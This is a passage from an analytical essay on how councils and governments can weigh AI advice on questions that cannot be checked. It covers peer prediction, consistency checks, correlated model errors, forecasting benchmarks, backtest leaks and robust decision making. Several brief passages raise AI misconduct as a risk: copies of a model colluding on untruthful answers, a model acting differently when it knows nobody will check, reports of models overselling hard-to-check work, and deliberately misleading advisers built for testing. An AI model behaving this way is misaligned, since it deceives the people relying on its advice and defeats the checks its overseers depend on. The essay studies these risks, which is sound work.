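ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share the group predicted)

Suppose 40% of the criminologists say the patrols had no effect, but the group predicted, on average, that 25% would. Their answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or +0.47. The other 60% score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, although they are the majority. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than everyone else does. They should therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

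This reasoning assumes a large group of people who would all have made the same predictions before seeing any evidence and would draw the same conclusions from it. Lehmann points out that people's initial predictions often differ a lot in published data. Participants can also collude, as in peer prediction. Even when the method works, it rewards sincerity, so a panel that sincerely accepts a flawed study of patrols will earn as much as one that has found the truth.

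Most experiments on the truth serum have not really tested the formula, because the researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most without explaining why. That assurance is effective by itself. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when it was real. People given the assurance said, hypothetically, that they would donate 47%. Lehmann calls giving this assurance the "intimidation method" and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these payment schemes for policy or business.

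This kind of assurance is unlikely to work for long on an AI system in training, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If many copies of a model were rewarded for agreeing with one another, they might well settle on untruthful answers, as the players in the online game did.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with a later forecast. People report probabilities one after another, and after each report the market closes with some fixed chance. If that chance is 10%, it closes after ten reports on average. The organiser then pays all but a few participants according to how close they came to the final forecast, r. Someone who reported p receives

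r ln(p) + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

which is highest when p equals r. This is the average log score that the report would earn if the event's true probability were r.

The method relies on the last forecaster knowing more than the earlier ones, because the last forecaster has seen their reports and some new evidence. The random ending helps because nobody knows in advance whose forecast will settle the market. But the last forecaster knows more only if the earlier reports contained real information. If everyone expects the market to stay near a famous institute's published figure, they can repeat that figure at no risk, and the final forecast will match it.

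### Picking out good forecasters

Peer scores can be useful even when nobody receives money for them. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested whether peer scores could identify good forecasters before any outcomes were known. The researchers took 14 sets of human forecasts on questions that had since been answered, ranked the forecasters by five kinds of peer score, and averaged the forecasts of those near the top. On Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better, these averages had a mean score of 0.22 to 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the average of all forecasters.

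This is good evidence that agreement can reveal skill, but the method can also fail badly. In one set, where 20 people answered 90 questions, all ten versions the researchers tried scored worse than answering 50% every time. The majority in that group was right on only 62% of the questions, compared with at least 86% in the large forecasting tournaments.

In theory, the scores work if the questions are similar to and independent of one another, and if the forecasters' information about each question is independent given the true answer. Questions about a mask mandate, a sea wall and a bank rescue are not similar enough. If the forecasters have all read the same mistaken report, their information is not independent in this way, and whoever repeats the report most faithfully will get the best peer score.

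### Whether one adviser's answers fit together

Consistency checks need only one adviser. Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that a city will build a sea wall, a 50% chance that the wall will be finished by 2035 if the city builds it, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The last number should be 60% of 50%, or 30%, so at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which from the arithmetic.

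Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test from ten rules of this kind. They followed earlier work by Fluri and colleagues, who had found in 2023 that GPT-4 broke even simple rules. Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. If a model gives an event a probability of p and its opposite a probability of q, the guaranteed profit is

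−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 100%. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.057. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points, but the formula gives more weight to errors near certainty.

The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed some of the checks. The last two columns give the correlation, across models, between the size of the violations and the Brier score. A positive number means less consistent models made worse forecasts. In each cell, the first figure is for questions from forecasting platforms and the second is for questions written from news articles.

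| Rule | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| An event is no more likely than something it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
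| All ten rules together | not given | 0.62, 0.49 |

The failure rates are two years old, and newer models may do better. Researchers have since found that training a small model on forecasting questions with known answers also made its long-range forecasts more consistent.

The correlation of 0.92 is strong, but it is the highest of ten and comes from a small number of models. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. Their error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not much lower than the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency violations across all ten rules. A second way of measuring violations gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Consistency is therefore some evidence of forecasting skill, but part of the correlation may only reflect general ability.

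Making a model more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to bring them closer to obeying a chosen consistency rule. The adjusted forecasts did not reliably follow the other rules better or predict the actual outcomes more accurately. A model can also perfectly satisfy the rules about opposites and rewording by answering 50% to every question. If developers rewarded consistency in training, they might get consistent but uninformative answers instead of better forecasts.

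### What a consistent answer can hide

An inconsistency puts a lower limit on a model's error. If a model assigns a 60% chance to the sea coming over the wall by 2080 and a 60% chance to it not doing so, at least one of those forecasts is wrong by ten points or more, whatever the true probability is. But a model's forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong by any amount. As with the forecasts of extinction, one model could forecast 2% and another 20% without either being inconsistent.

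Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on 900 questions that will all have answers by the end of 2028. Researchers can then test whether the models that were most consistent about events years away also forecast them best.

The same kind of check works on questions that will never have an answer. If a model estimates that the patrols prevented 200 robberies in the whole city, but 150 in the northern half and 100 in the southern half, the estimates cannot all be right. The check can also expose inconsistent value judgements. If a model recommends funding a school over a sea wall, the sea wall over a clinic, and the clinic over the school, all at the same cost, a council cannot rank the three projects from its recommendations. Fixing the contradiction would produce a ranking, though residents could still reject the values behind it.

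### Agreement between AI models

A user who can't check an answer can ask several AI systems and trust what most of them say, but how much this helps depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they are right 84% of the time when they agree. If one copies the other on every question, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time. If the second copies the first on half of the questions and judges the rest independently, they are right 75% of the time when they agree.

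Asking one model the same question many times is much like asking copies of that model, because averaging the answers removes their random variation but not their shared bias.

Different models are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Among 349 models tested on about 12,000 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

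Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who consults only the most accurate systems may therefore get less independent advice.

The figures show that a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent. A comparison with random choice cannot establish that models are more alike than human experts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also agree on them more often than random choice predicts.

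Sometimes nearly every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. A few such cases could be errors in the answer key, but a user without the key would have seen almost unanimous agreement either way.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which dissenting model is right, or even which model is best overall.

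A large panel may add little, as the earlier formula for forecasts with shared causes roughly shows. If the errors of 15 models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts is worth about as much as averaging 1.9 independent forecasts. With 100 models, the figure rises only to about 2.

Shared errors also affect AI judges. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes it would have made itself. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken. A developer who used such a judge on policy questions could therefore mark down a new model for correcting a mistake the judge still makes.

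All these measurements come from questions with answer keys, and nobody can calculate how often two models are wrong together about the effect of a tax cut. Shared errors may well be a worse problem on such questions. Anna, Bob and Charlie could at least choose between a quick search and serious modelling, but the models' training texts are largely the same and include the same published estimates. If those texts contain one well-known figure for how many robberies extra patrols prevent, ten models may repeat it, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the original study.

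Organisers can make agreement more informative by giving the models different evidence. Working separately, one model could estimate the effect of the patrols from police records alone and another from a survey of victims. A fault in the police records could then mislead only the first. If the two estimates were 50 and 400 robberies, the council would know that at least one was wrong by 175 or more. If both were about 200, the council would have more reason to believe them than if both models had read the same records. The models could still share a mistaken assumption about what would have happened without the patrols.

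## What a record on answerable questions shows about the rest

A council that cannot check what two AI models say about its patrols can still look at each model's record on questions that have since been answered. If one has forecast prices, elections and court rulings well, the councillors may decide it deserves some trust about the patrols too.

Judging an AI's answers to uncheckable questions by its record on answerable ones assumes that both sets of questions call on the same skill. A doctor's good record of diagnosing pneumonia is a reason to trust her diagnosis of bronchitis, but not her view on whether a dying patient should refuse treatment.

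Suppose a model is right on 80% of the yes-or-no questions that people can check. Let s be the probability that its skill carries over in full to the others, and assume that it would otherwise do no better than a coin. Its expected accuracy on the unchecked questions is

0.8s + 0.5(1 − s)

This is 77% if s is 90% and 53% if s is 10%. Another 10,000 checkable questions of the same kind would make the 80% more precise but would not change s.

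Evidence about how far skill carries over from one kind of question to another has to come from comparing kinds that both have answers, such as forecasts for next month and for next year. If the models that do well on one also do well on the other, the skill carries over at least that far. It also helps to know how a model earned its score, because it may have relied on something available only for checkable questions.

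### AI forecasters in late 2026

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, scores people and AI systems as the answers to its questions become known. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, and half from "market" questions taken from forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the scores no longer clearly separate several AI systems from superforecasters. The superforecasters scored ahead of the best AI system, which came from a company called Cassi AI, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead at least that large for the superforecasters about 41% of the time.

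ForecastBench converts a Brier score b, adjusted for question difficulty, into 100 × (1 − √b), so answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives overall scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own model, which ranked fourth. On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Cassi's system had passed them by July.

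Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. Its paper *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the organisers have to extrapolate from those to newer questions. The institute admits this and plans to test superforecasters again this autumn. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, adds that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions, too few to distinguish forecasters of similar skill.

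On Metaculus, professional forecasters were clearly ahead of AI until recently. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, they beat a team of the best bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, winning the last by 20 points on a scale where zero means equal performance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

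Then, on 5 September 2026, an AI system won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the developer of the winning system spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had compared earlier AI successes in the cup to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests.

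The models' forecasts are clearly more accurate than the base rate alone. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about whether events would happen within about ten weeks. About 29% of the events happened, so someone who forecast 29% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.21. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134, where lower scores are better.

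### What the scores rely on

Some of this success depends on help that nobody can get for an uncheckable question. When the organisers of ForecastBench gave models the current market price, several copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact number. *The copier line* examined more than 400,000 resolved forecasts and found no entrant that reliably beat the price it had been given. A model can earn a good score by copying the price, but no market quotes a price for the number of robberies that patrols prevented. Dataset questions have a similar weakness, since a long series of past values gives a forecaster most of what they need.

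The questions resolved so far also cover mostly short periods. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench asks about periods of up to ten years, but that most of its resolved questions are the shortest ones. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the newspaper that human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts that span years, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

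Answering policy questions may also require the models' weakest skills. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert forecasters found that leading AI systems failed mainly at judging the incentives of political and business leaders and whether those leaders would follow through on their plans. To tell a mayor what a new patrol scheme will do, for example, a model has to judge whether the police chief will carry it out.

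### Backtesting and leaks

Developers can avoid waiting for results by backtesting, which means asking a model about events that happened after its training data ends. If the data ends in April, a developer who already knows the result of a June election can score the model's forecast at once, change the instructions and try again. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that most of the work on the company's bot, which was then ranked first of 163 in a Metaculus tournament, used questions that already had answers.

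A backtest is fair only if nothing from after the cut-off reaches the model, and this is hard to ensure:

- The training data may run later than the developer thinks. Some models give inconsistent cut-off dates when asked.
- A search engine set to show only old pages may return an article that its publisher has since updated, or rank pages by what later proved important.
- The question itself can give something away. "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister by 17 July?" reveals that somebody will be.

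Even a few leaks can substantially improve a model's backtest score. Suppose a model's Brier score would be 0.20 without leaks, but it finds the answers to 15% of the questions and scores almost zero on those. Its backtest score will be 0.17, and that improvement of 0.03 is as large as the gap between GPT-5 and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash in Bosse and colleagues' test. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a number of papers claiming that language models beat superforecasters relied on backtests. Leaks also lead us to overestimate how well a model would do on uncheckable questions, because they improve scores only where there is an answer to leak.

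### Training on the news

Past events can be used to train models as well as test them. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into roughly 52,000 questions, called OpenForesight. At one stage, more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer. Training on questions with such leaks made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The researchers removed the leaks and let the model consult only articles published at least a month before the event.

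The model had to give one answer and the probability q that it was right. The reward was

- 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer;
- −q² for a wrong one.

The terms containing q are a form of Brier score, and the extra 1 rewards a correct answer. Without it, a guess with a 10% chance of being right would score only 0.01 on average, and a model trained that way answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. With it, the same guess scores 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra 1 doesn't depend on q, so it gives the model no incentive to overstate its confidence.

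On 302 new questions about events from May to August 2025, the small trained model had a better Brier score than a model 15 times its size. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, one on short factual questions and two on academic subjects such as chemistry. This is evidence that calibration learned from forecasting transfers to other kinds of questions.

Other results in the same study point the other way. In a smaller experiment, training on yes-or-no questions raised the score on open-ended forecasts only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. The open-ended training did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Since skill can fail to transfer between question formats, it may also fail to transfer from questions about next month's news to questions about the year 2080.

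Chandak and colleagues could test forecasts for dates up to 2028 for consistency but not accuracy. In their detailed results, contradictions fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although the main text gives 44% and 19%. Contradictions between forecasts for an event and for its opposite became more serious.

### Predicting experiments

Questions about the effects of policies have a closer test. A randomised experiment measures an average effect, so researchers can check a model's prediction against it. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each treatment, such as a persuasive message, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished, and so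 could not have been in its training data, and human forecasters were no more accurate than the model.

A high correlation shows that a model's predictions tend to be larger where the true effects are larger, but not that the predictions are the right size. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is twice the true effect. GPT-4's predictions tended to be too large. They were also less accurate for a further set of nine very large studies that each compared many treatments.

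Most of these experiments showed people something and recorded their opinions soon afterwards, whereas the mayor's patrols would affect police, robbers and shopkeepers over several years. The results support asking a model which of five leaflets is likely to change the most minds. They offer much less support for relying on its estimate of what a national tax cut would do, because the collection included no experiment of that kind.

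### Worlds that can be rerun

The American intelligence agencies had a similar problem with lessons from history. An analyst who reviews a failure may conclude that another method would have prevented it, but nobody can go back and try that method. IARPA, the agencies' research funder, ran a programme called FOCUS to find better ways of making such judgements. It tested them by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. Organisers can rerun a simulation with something changed, so anyone can check a counterfactual prediction against the result.

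*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Each model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will be true between turns 90 and 270. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play on from there.

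The models read the reports almost perfectly but forecast poorly. The average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 for turn 90 and 0.264 for turn 270. The second score is worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would get. In a related analysis, a model estimated amounts that each treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. For the last two dates, about half of the treasuries fell below them. There were only 11 worlds, so these errors are far from independent, but they show how quickly a forecaster can become useless as the horizon grows.

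Models that did well in the game also tended to do well on the real ForecastBench, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. The game scores correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with a general index of AI capability, so the shared skill may be general ability rather than anything specific to forecasting.

The tests with a changed game are small, and Lee and colleagues call them demonstrations. All nine models showed a small average gain on the measure used for these tests. But when Claude Opus 4.5 was told that a civilisation would become a republic, its Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360, while an empty condition made almost no difference. The model was responding to the change, but a score of 0.360 gives little reason to think it responded correctly.

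Evidence from real events is also discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

The same post describes a way to get from conditional forecasts to causal ones. A model could make a separate forecast for every combination of background facts, then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for a machine. In the earlier mask example, comparing severe waves with severe waves and mild with mild gives the right answer, 60,000 fewer deaths on average. The method fails if the list of facts leaves out something that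 affects both the decision and the deaths, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has shown how well it works.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Peter Hase and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that language models trained on easy questions, such as school science, often did nearly as well on university-level questions as models trained on the harder questions. This matters because people can mark school science reliably and cheaply.

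In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI team led by Collin Burns trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, many of them wrong. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model on standard language tasks. It gained far less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which was the closest of the tasks tested to a value judgement.

In both studies the hard questions had answer keys, which the researchers needed to measure success. A university physics question is harder than a school one, but both have answers that physicists accept. The results are encouraging for questions that just take a lot of work to check, but they provide little evidence about questions on which experts accept no common answer.

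### Finnveden's case for validation

In two essays, the researcher Lukas Finnveden makes the strongest case for relying on such transfer. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) points out that developers can control what an AI system has seen much better than anyone can control what a person has seen. Developers can therefore test, as often as they like, whether the system works out answers it has never seen. Repeated success would suggest that it reports honestly and that its methods lead to the truth. The tests would also show which kinds of argument tend to be right, and people could then use those kinds on questions whose answers can't be checked.

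Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) discusses how forecasts that can be checked soon could improve longer-range ones. There are enough questions about tomorrow's news for a model to learn rules of thumb that nobody can put into words. There are fewer about events one to twelve months away, but developers can still compare strategies and keep the ones that work. Finnveden expects to have no outcomes to train on beyond a year, and would use the medium-range questions as a "lab" for the longer ones. People have to understand the lessons drawn from them. "Arguments from analogy work badly" might hold for a forecast about 2080, but there is no reason to expect the same of a 100,000-word prompt that happens to score well.

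The second essay also proposes a hostile test in which a team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it can. If people do not notice on questions with known answers, they should assume that they would not notice on questions whose answers cannot be checked. Developers might also train a model only on text from before a certain date, perhaps 30 years ago, and immediately score its long-range forecasts against what happened. But there may be too little old text to train a capable model, and any AI system used to write more would know what happened after that date.

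The objection is that long-run, unprecedented and value-laden questions differ in kind from anything tested in the lab. Tetlock's study of nuclear forecasts shows the risk for long-run questions. The rule that no country would get the bomb did worst over 25 years, but a lab using the five-year results would have had no reason to reject it.

Forecasts of AI progress show a similar problem with unprecedented events. Forecasters usually do well by starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little, but Astral Codex Ten reports that this has repeatedly led the best human and AI forecasters to underestimate AI. One defence is that these failures amount to a single failure, since all AI capabilities tend to rise together. When researchers told AI forecasters to assume fast progress, the systems raised all their AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implied.

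A model might also behave differently when it can tell that nobody will check its answer, and it can tell this from the date 2080 in a question alone. Greenblatt's reports of models overselling hard-to-check work suggest that the worry is realistic. Finnveden's hostile test addresses it only partly, because the test uses questions that have answers.

The objection describes a difference of degree for distant forecasts, and a model trained on old text could help measure that difference. The objection is decisive for questions about values, because the lab would have no known correct answers to check against.

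### How far the record carries

The table grades each class of question introduced at the start by how much a good record on answerable questions should count. The grades are judgements, since nobody has measured how well such a record carries over to questions that have no answers.

| Class of question | Closest test with known answers | How far a good record carries |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a policy | Randomised experiments, simulated worlds | Fairly well to changes like those in the experiments, weakly to a single national policy |
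| Distant forecast | Questions due within months | Well for a few months, weakly after several years |
| Probability of a unique event | Other improbable events | Weakly |
| Forecast that changes its outcome | Forecasts that few people acted on | Weakly once many people act on it |
| Value judgement | None | Not at all |
| Cost-benefit total | Measurable costs and quantities | Fairly well to near-term quantities, not at all to the prices of lives and of the future |
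| Wicked problem | Parts with an agreed measure | Only to those parts |

Given the grade for cost-benefit totals, a council should split the sea wall's total into its parts before asking about anyone's record. If a model has forecast storm damage well, the council has some reason to trust its estimate that the wall would prevent $2 million of damage in an early year, but that record is no reason to accept the model's discount rate of 3%.

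A good record can attract so many readers to an AI system that its forecasts change outcomes, which makes the record weaker evidence about later forecasts. If millions of people read the system's warnings of bank failures, a warning could start a run, but the system earned its earlier scores when too few people read its warnings for that to happen.

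## Making decisions on answers that cannot be checked

Even if a model's record is no reason to trust its answer about the year 2080, the council still has to vote on the sea wall. Sometimes every plausible answer leads to the same decision, so the council can vote without knowing whether the model is right. When plausible answers lead to different decisions, it can look for a plan that would do reasonably well under most of them, or take a smaller first step and see what happens.

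### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $500 billion of damage. If that chance is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × p × $500 billion, so it pays for itself when

p > 1/(0.5 × 500) = 0.4%

If two AI systems estimate the chance at 1% and 3%, the government should pay for the measure either way, so settling the dispute would not change the decision. If the estimates are 0.1% and 1%, the dispute matters because the threshold for paying lies between them.

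The threshold assumes that the measure halves the chance, which may be just as hard to check. If the measure cuts the chance by only a tenth, the threshold rises to 2%, and the decision then depends on whether the chance is 1% or 3%.

A measure can also pass the threshold without being the best one available. Suppose a stronger measure costs $5 billion and cuts the chance by 80%. It costs $4 billion more than the first measure and removes another 30% of the expected loss, so it is the better choice only if p is above 4/(0.3 × 500), or about 2.7%. The advisers who say 1% and 3% then agree that the government should act, but disagree about which measure it should choose.

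The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $5 billion. A country that might never recover from the larger loss has reason to act at a lower probability.

### Robust decision making

A single threshold is less useful when a plan depends on dozens of uncertain inputs. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

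The idea grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged supporters of the simulations to predict the war. The supporters declined, saying that the models were meant to provide insight, and the sceptics wondered how useful insight from an unreliable predictor could be. Lempert later answered that a model can be useful if it helps a commander decide which ships to bring, even if it cannot predict who will win.

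Analysts using the method start with one or more plans and run each through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of uncertain inputs each time. A search program then looks for a short description of the futures in which a plan misses its goals. Decision makers use that description to improve the plan or propose a new one, which the analysts test in the same way. The aim is to find a plan that does tolerably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any.

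One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. Agreements from 1922 and 1944 allot 16.5 million acre-feet (about 20 billion cubic metres) of its water a year to seven American states and Mexico. Nobody knows how much water the river will carry as the climate warms. In a study completed in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states combined many sequences of river flow with different levels of demand and operating rules to produce 23,508 possible futures running to 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a large reservoir, above 1,000 feet in elevation.

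The study found that, under existing management, that goal was in danger if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Water managers can use this finding without agreeing on how likely such a drought is.

The study then tested remedies such as conservation, water reuse and desalination. The analysts set triggers rather than starting dates, so the next remedy on the list would begin when the reservoirs or the previous five years' flow fell below a stated level. A follow-up analysis compared plans of this kind with two fixed ones: existing management, which did badly in dry futures, and adopting every remedy at once, which did badly in wet ones. The plans with triggers were more balanced.

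The choice of remedies still depended on probabilities. The follow-up found that if the chance of a severe decline in flow was around 30%, the listed remedies would probably not be enough, and the region would need larger changes such as new ways of pricing water. Planners who put that chance at 5% would still have to settle their disagreement with those who put it at 50%.

### Minimax regret and the option nobody picks

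Robust decision making often compares plans by their regret, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan would have had in that future. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This rule, called minimax regret, can be used without estimating how likely each future is.

Suppose a city might face either a steady rise in sea level or stronger storms. It could build a wall, raise the ground, or build a gate that closes during storms but cannot hold back a permanent rise. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage in millions of dollars.

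| Plan | Cost if the sea rises steadily | Cost if storms get fiercer | Largest regret, no gate on offer | Largest regret, gate on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100 | 300 | 50 | 200 |
| Raised ground | 250 | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| Storm gate | 400 | 100 | – | 300 |

If the council considers only the first two plans, the rule leads it to choose the wall, which costs at most $50 million more than the alternative. When an engineer adds the gate as an option, the lowest possible cost in a stormy future falls from $250 million to $100 million. This raises the wall's largest regret to $200 million, so the council switches to raised ground, even though it is not going to build the gate.

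This violates Chernoff's condition, the principle that an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen when other options are removed. *ProblemSet1 Decisions Under Ignorance*, a university exercise, gives the example of a diner who chooses chocolate cake over lemon cake and ice cream, then switches to lemon cake after hearing that the ice cream has run out.

Choosing the plan that is best in the most futures has a similar defect, because the result can depend on how the plans are divided. Suppose a carbon tax alone is best in 40% of futures and a tax combined with a subsidy is best in the other 60%. If somebody splits the combined policy into a generous version and a modest one, each might be best in 30%, and the tax alone would win.

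In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. They suggest counting the cases in which a plan meets a fixed standard that doesn't depend on the other plans. If the city will accept any cost up to $275 million, raised ground meets the standard in both futures and the wall in only one, whether or not the gate is an option. But if the limit is $200 million, raised ground doesn't meet it in either future, so somebody has to decide where to set the standard.

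Lempert and colleagues defended regret by arguing that leaders want choices that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this argument less weight, especially where catastrophe is possible. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

### Making one decision into several

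A council can also change the decision so that it can check some of the answer before committing itself. For the earlier proposal to lower a city's speed limit, the council could introduce the new limit in a randomly chosen third of its neighbourhoods and extend it to the others after two years. It could have the rule expire after five years unless councillors renew it, and state in advance that it will restore the old limit if measured speeds fall by less than a certain amount. Stating the condition beforehand makes it harder for either side to redefine success once the results are in.

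One of RAND's early studies of climate policy simulated a subsidy for a clean technology that ended permanently once the technology's market share passed a target, or if the share was still below a minimum after a set number of years. Dudley (2025), commenting on the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, asked for more guidance to American agencies on designing regulations that officials can learn from and evaluate afterwards.

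However, a two-year pilot in a third of the city would delay the lower limit everywhere else. If the AI system was right that the limit would prevent three deaths a year across the city, about four more people would die during the delay. If it was wrong, the delay would save drivers about 1.6 million hours. The pilot could show whether drivers slow down, but it would be far too small to show an effect on deaths, since a third of the city has only about four a year.

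Some decisions can't be divided in this way. An unfinished sea wall doesn't hold back the sea, and a country can't try a currency union in a few towns. A pilot is useless if its effects appear only after the rule expires, and dangerous if the first failure could be catastrophic. An expiry date can also make a rule less effective, because a company may not buy equipment that lasts 30 years to comply with a rule that may lapse in five.

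Even then, the council may be able to pay to keep a choice open. Suppose a low wall costs $100 million but would leave the city with $500 million of damage if the sea rose fast, while a high wall costs $250 million and prevents the damage. Of these two, the high wall has the lower expected cost if the chance of a fast rise is above 30%, so advisers who put that chance at 20% and 60% disagree about what to build. Suppose the city can also build a low wall with stronger foundations for $120 million, and raise it later for another $160 million if necessary. Ignoring discounting, this option has the lowest expected cost for any chance between about 6% and 81%, so both advisers should recommend it.

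The calculation assumes that the city will recognise a fast rise in time to act, which the Colorado analysis gives some reason to doubt. It followed an imaginary planner who in 2012 put the chance of a severe decline in the river's flow at 25% and revised that figure as data arrived. In a future where a severe decline occurred, the planner had ruled out normal conditions by 2040 but still could not be sure that the decline was severe.

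### Who chooses the futures

Analysts who use robust decision making avoid choosing one forecast, but they still have to choose which futures to test a plan against. In RAND's climate study, analysts used 1,611 futures and assumed that no new technology could spread faster than the fastest rate seen in the past. That assumption is reasonable, but a plan tested only in those futures might fail if solar power spreads faster than that.

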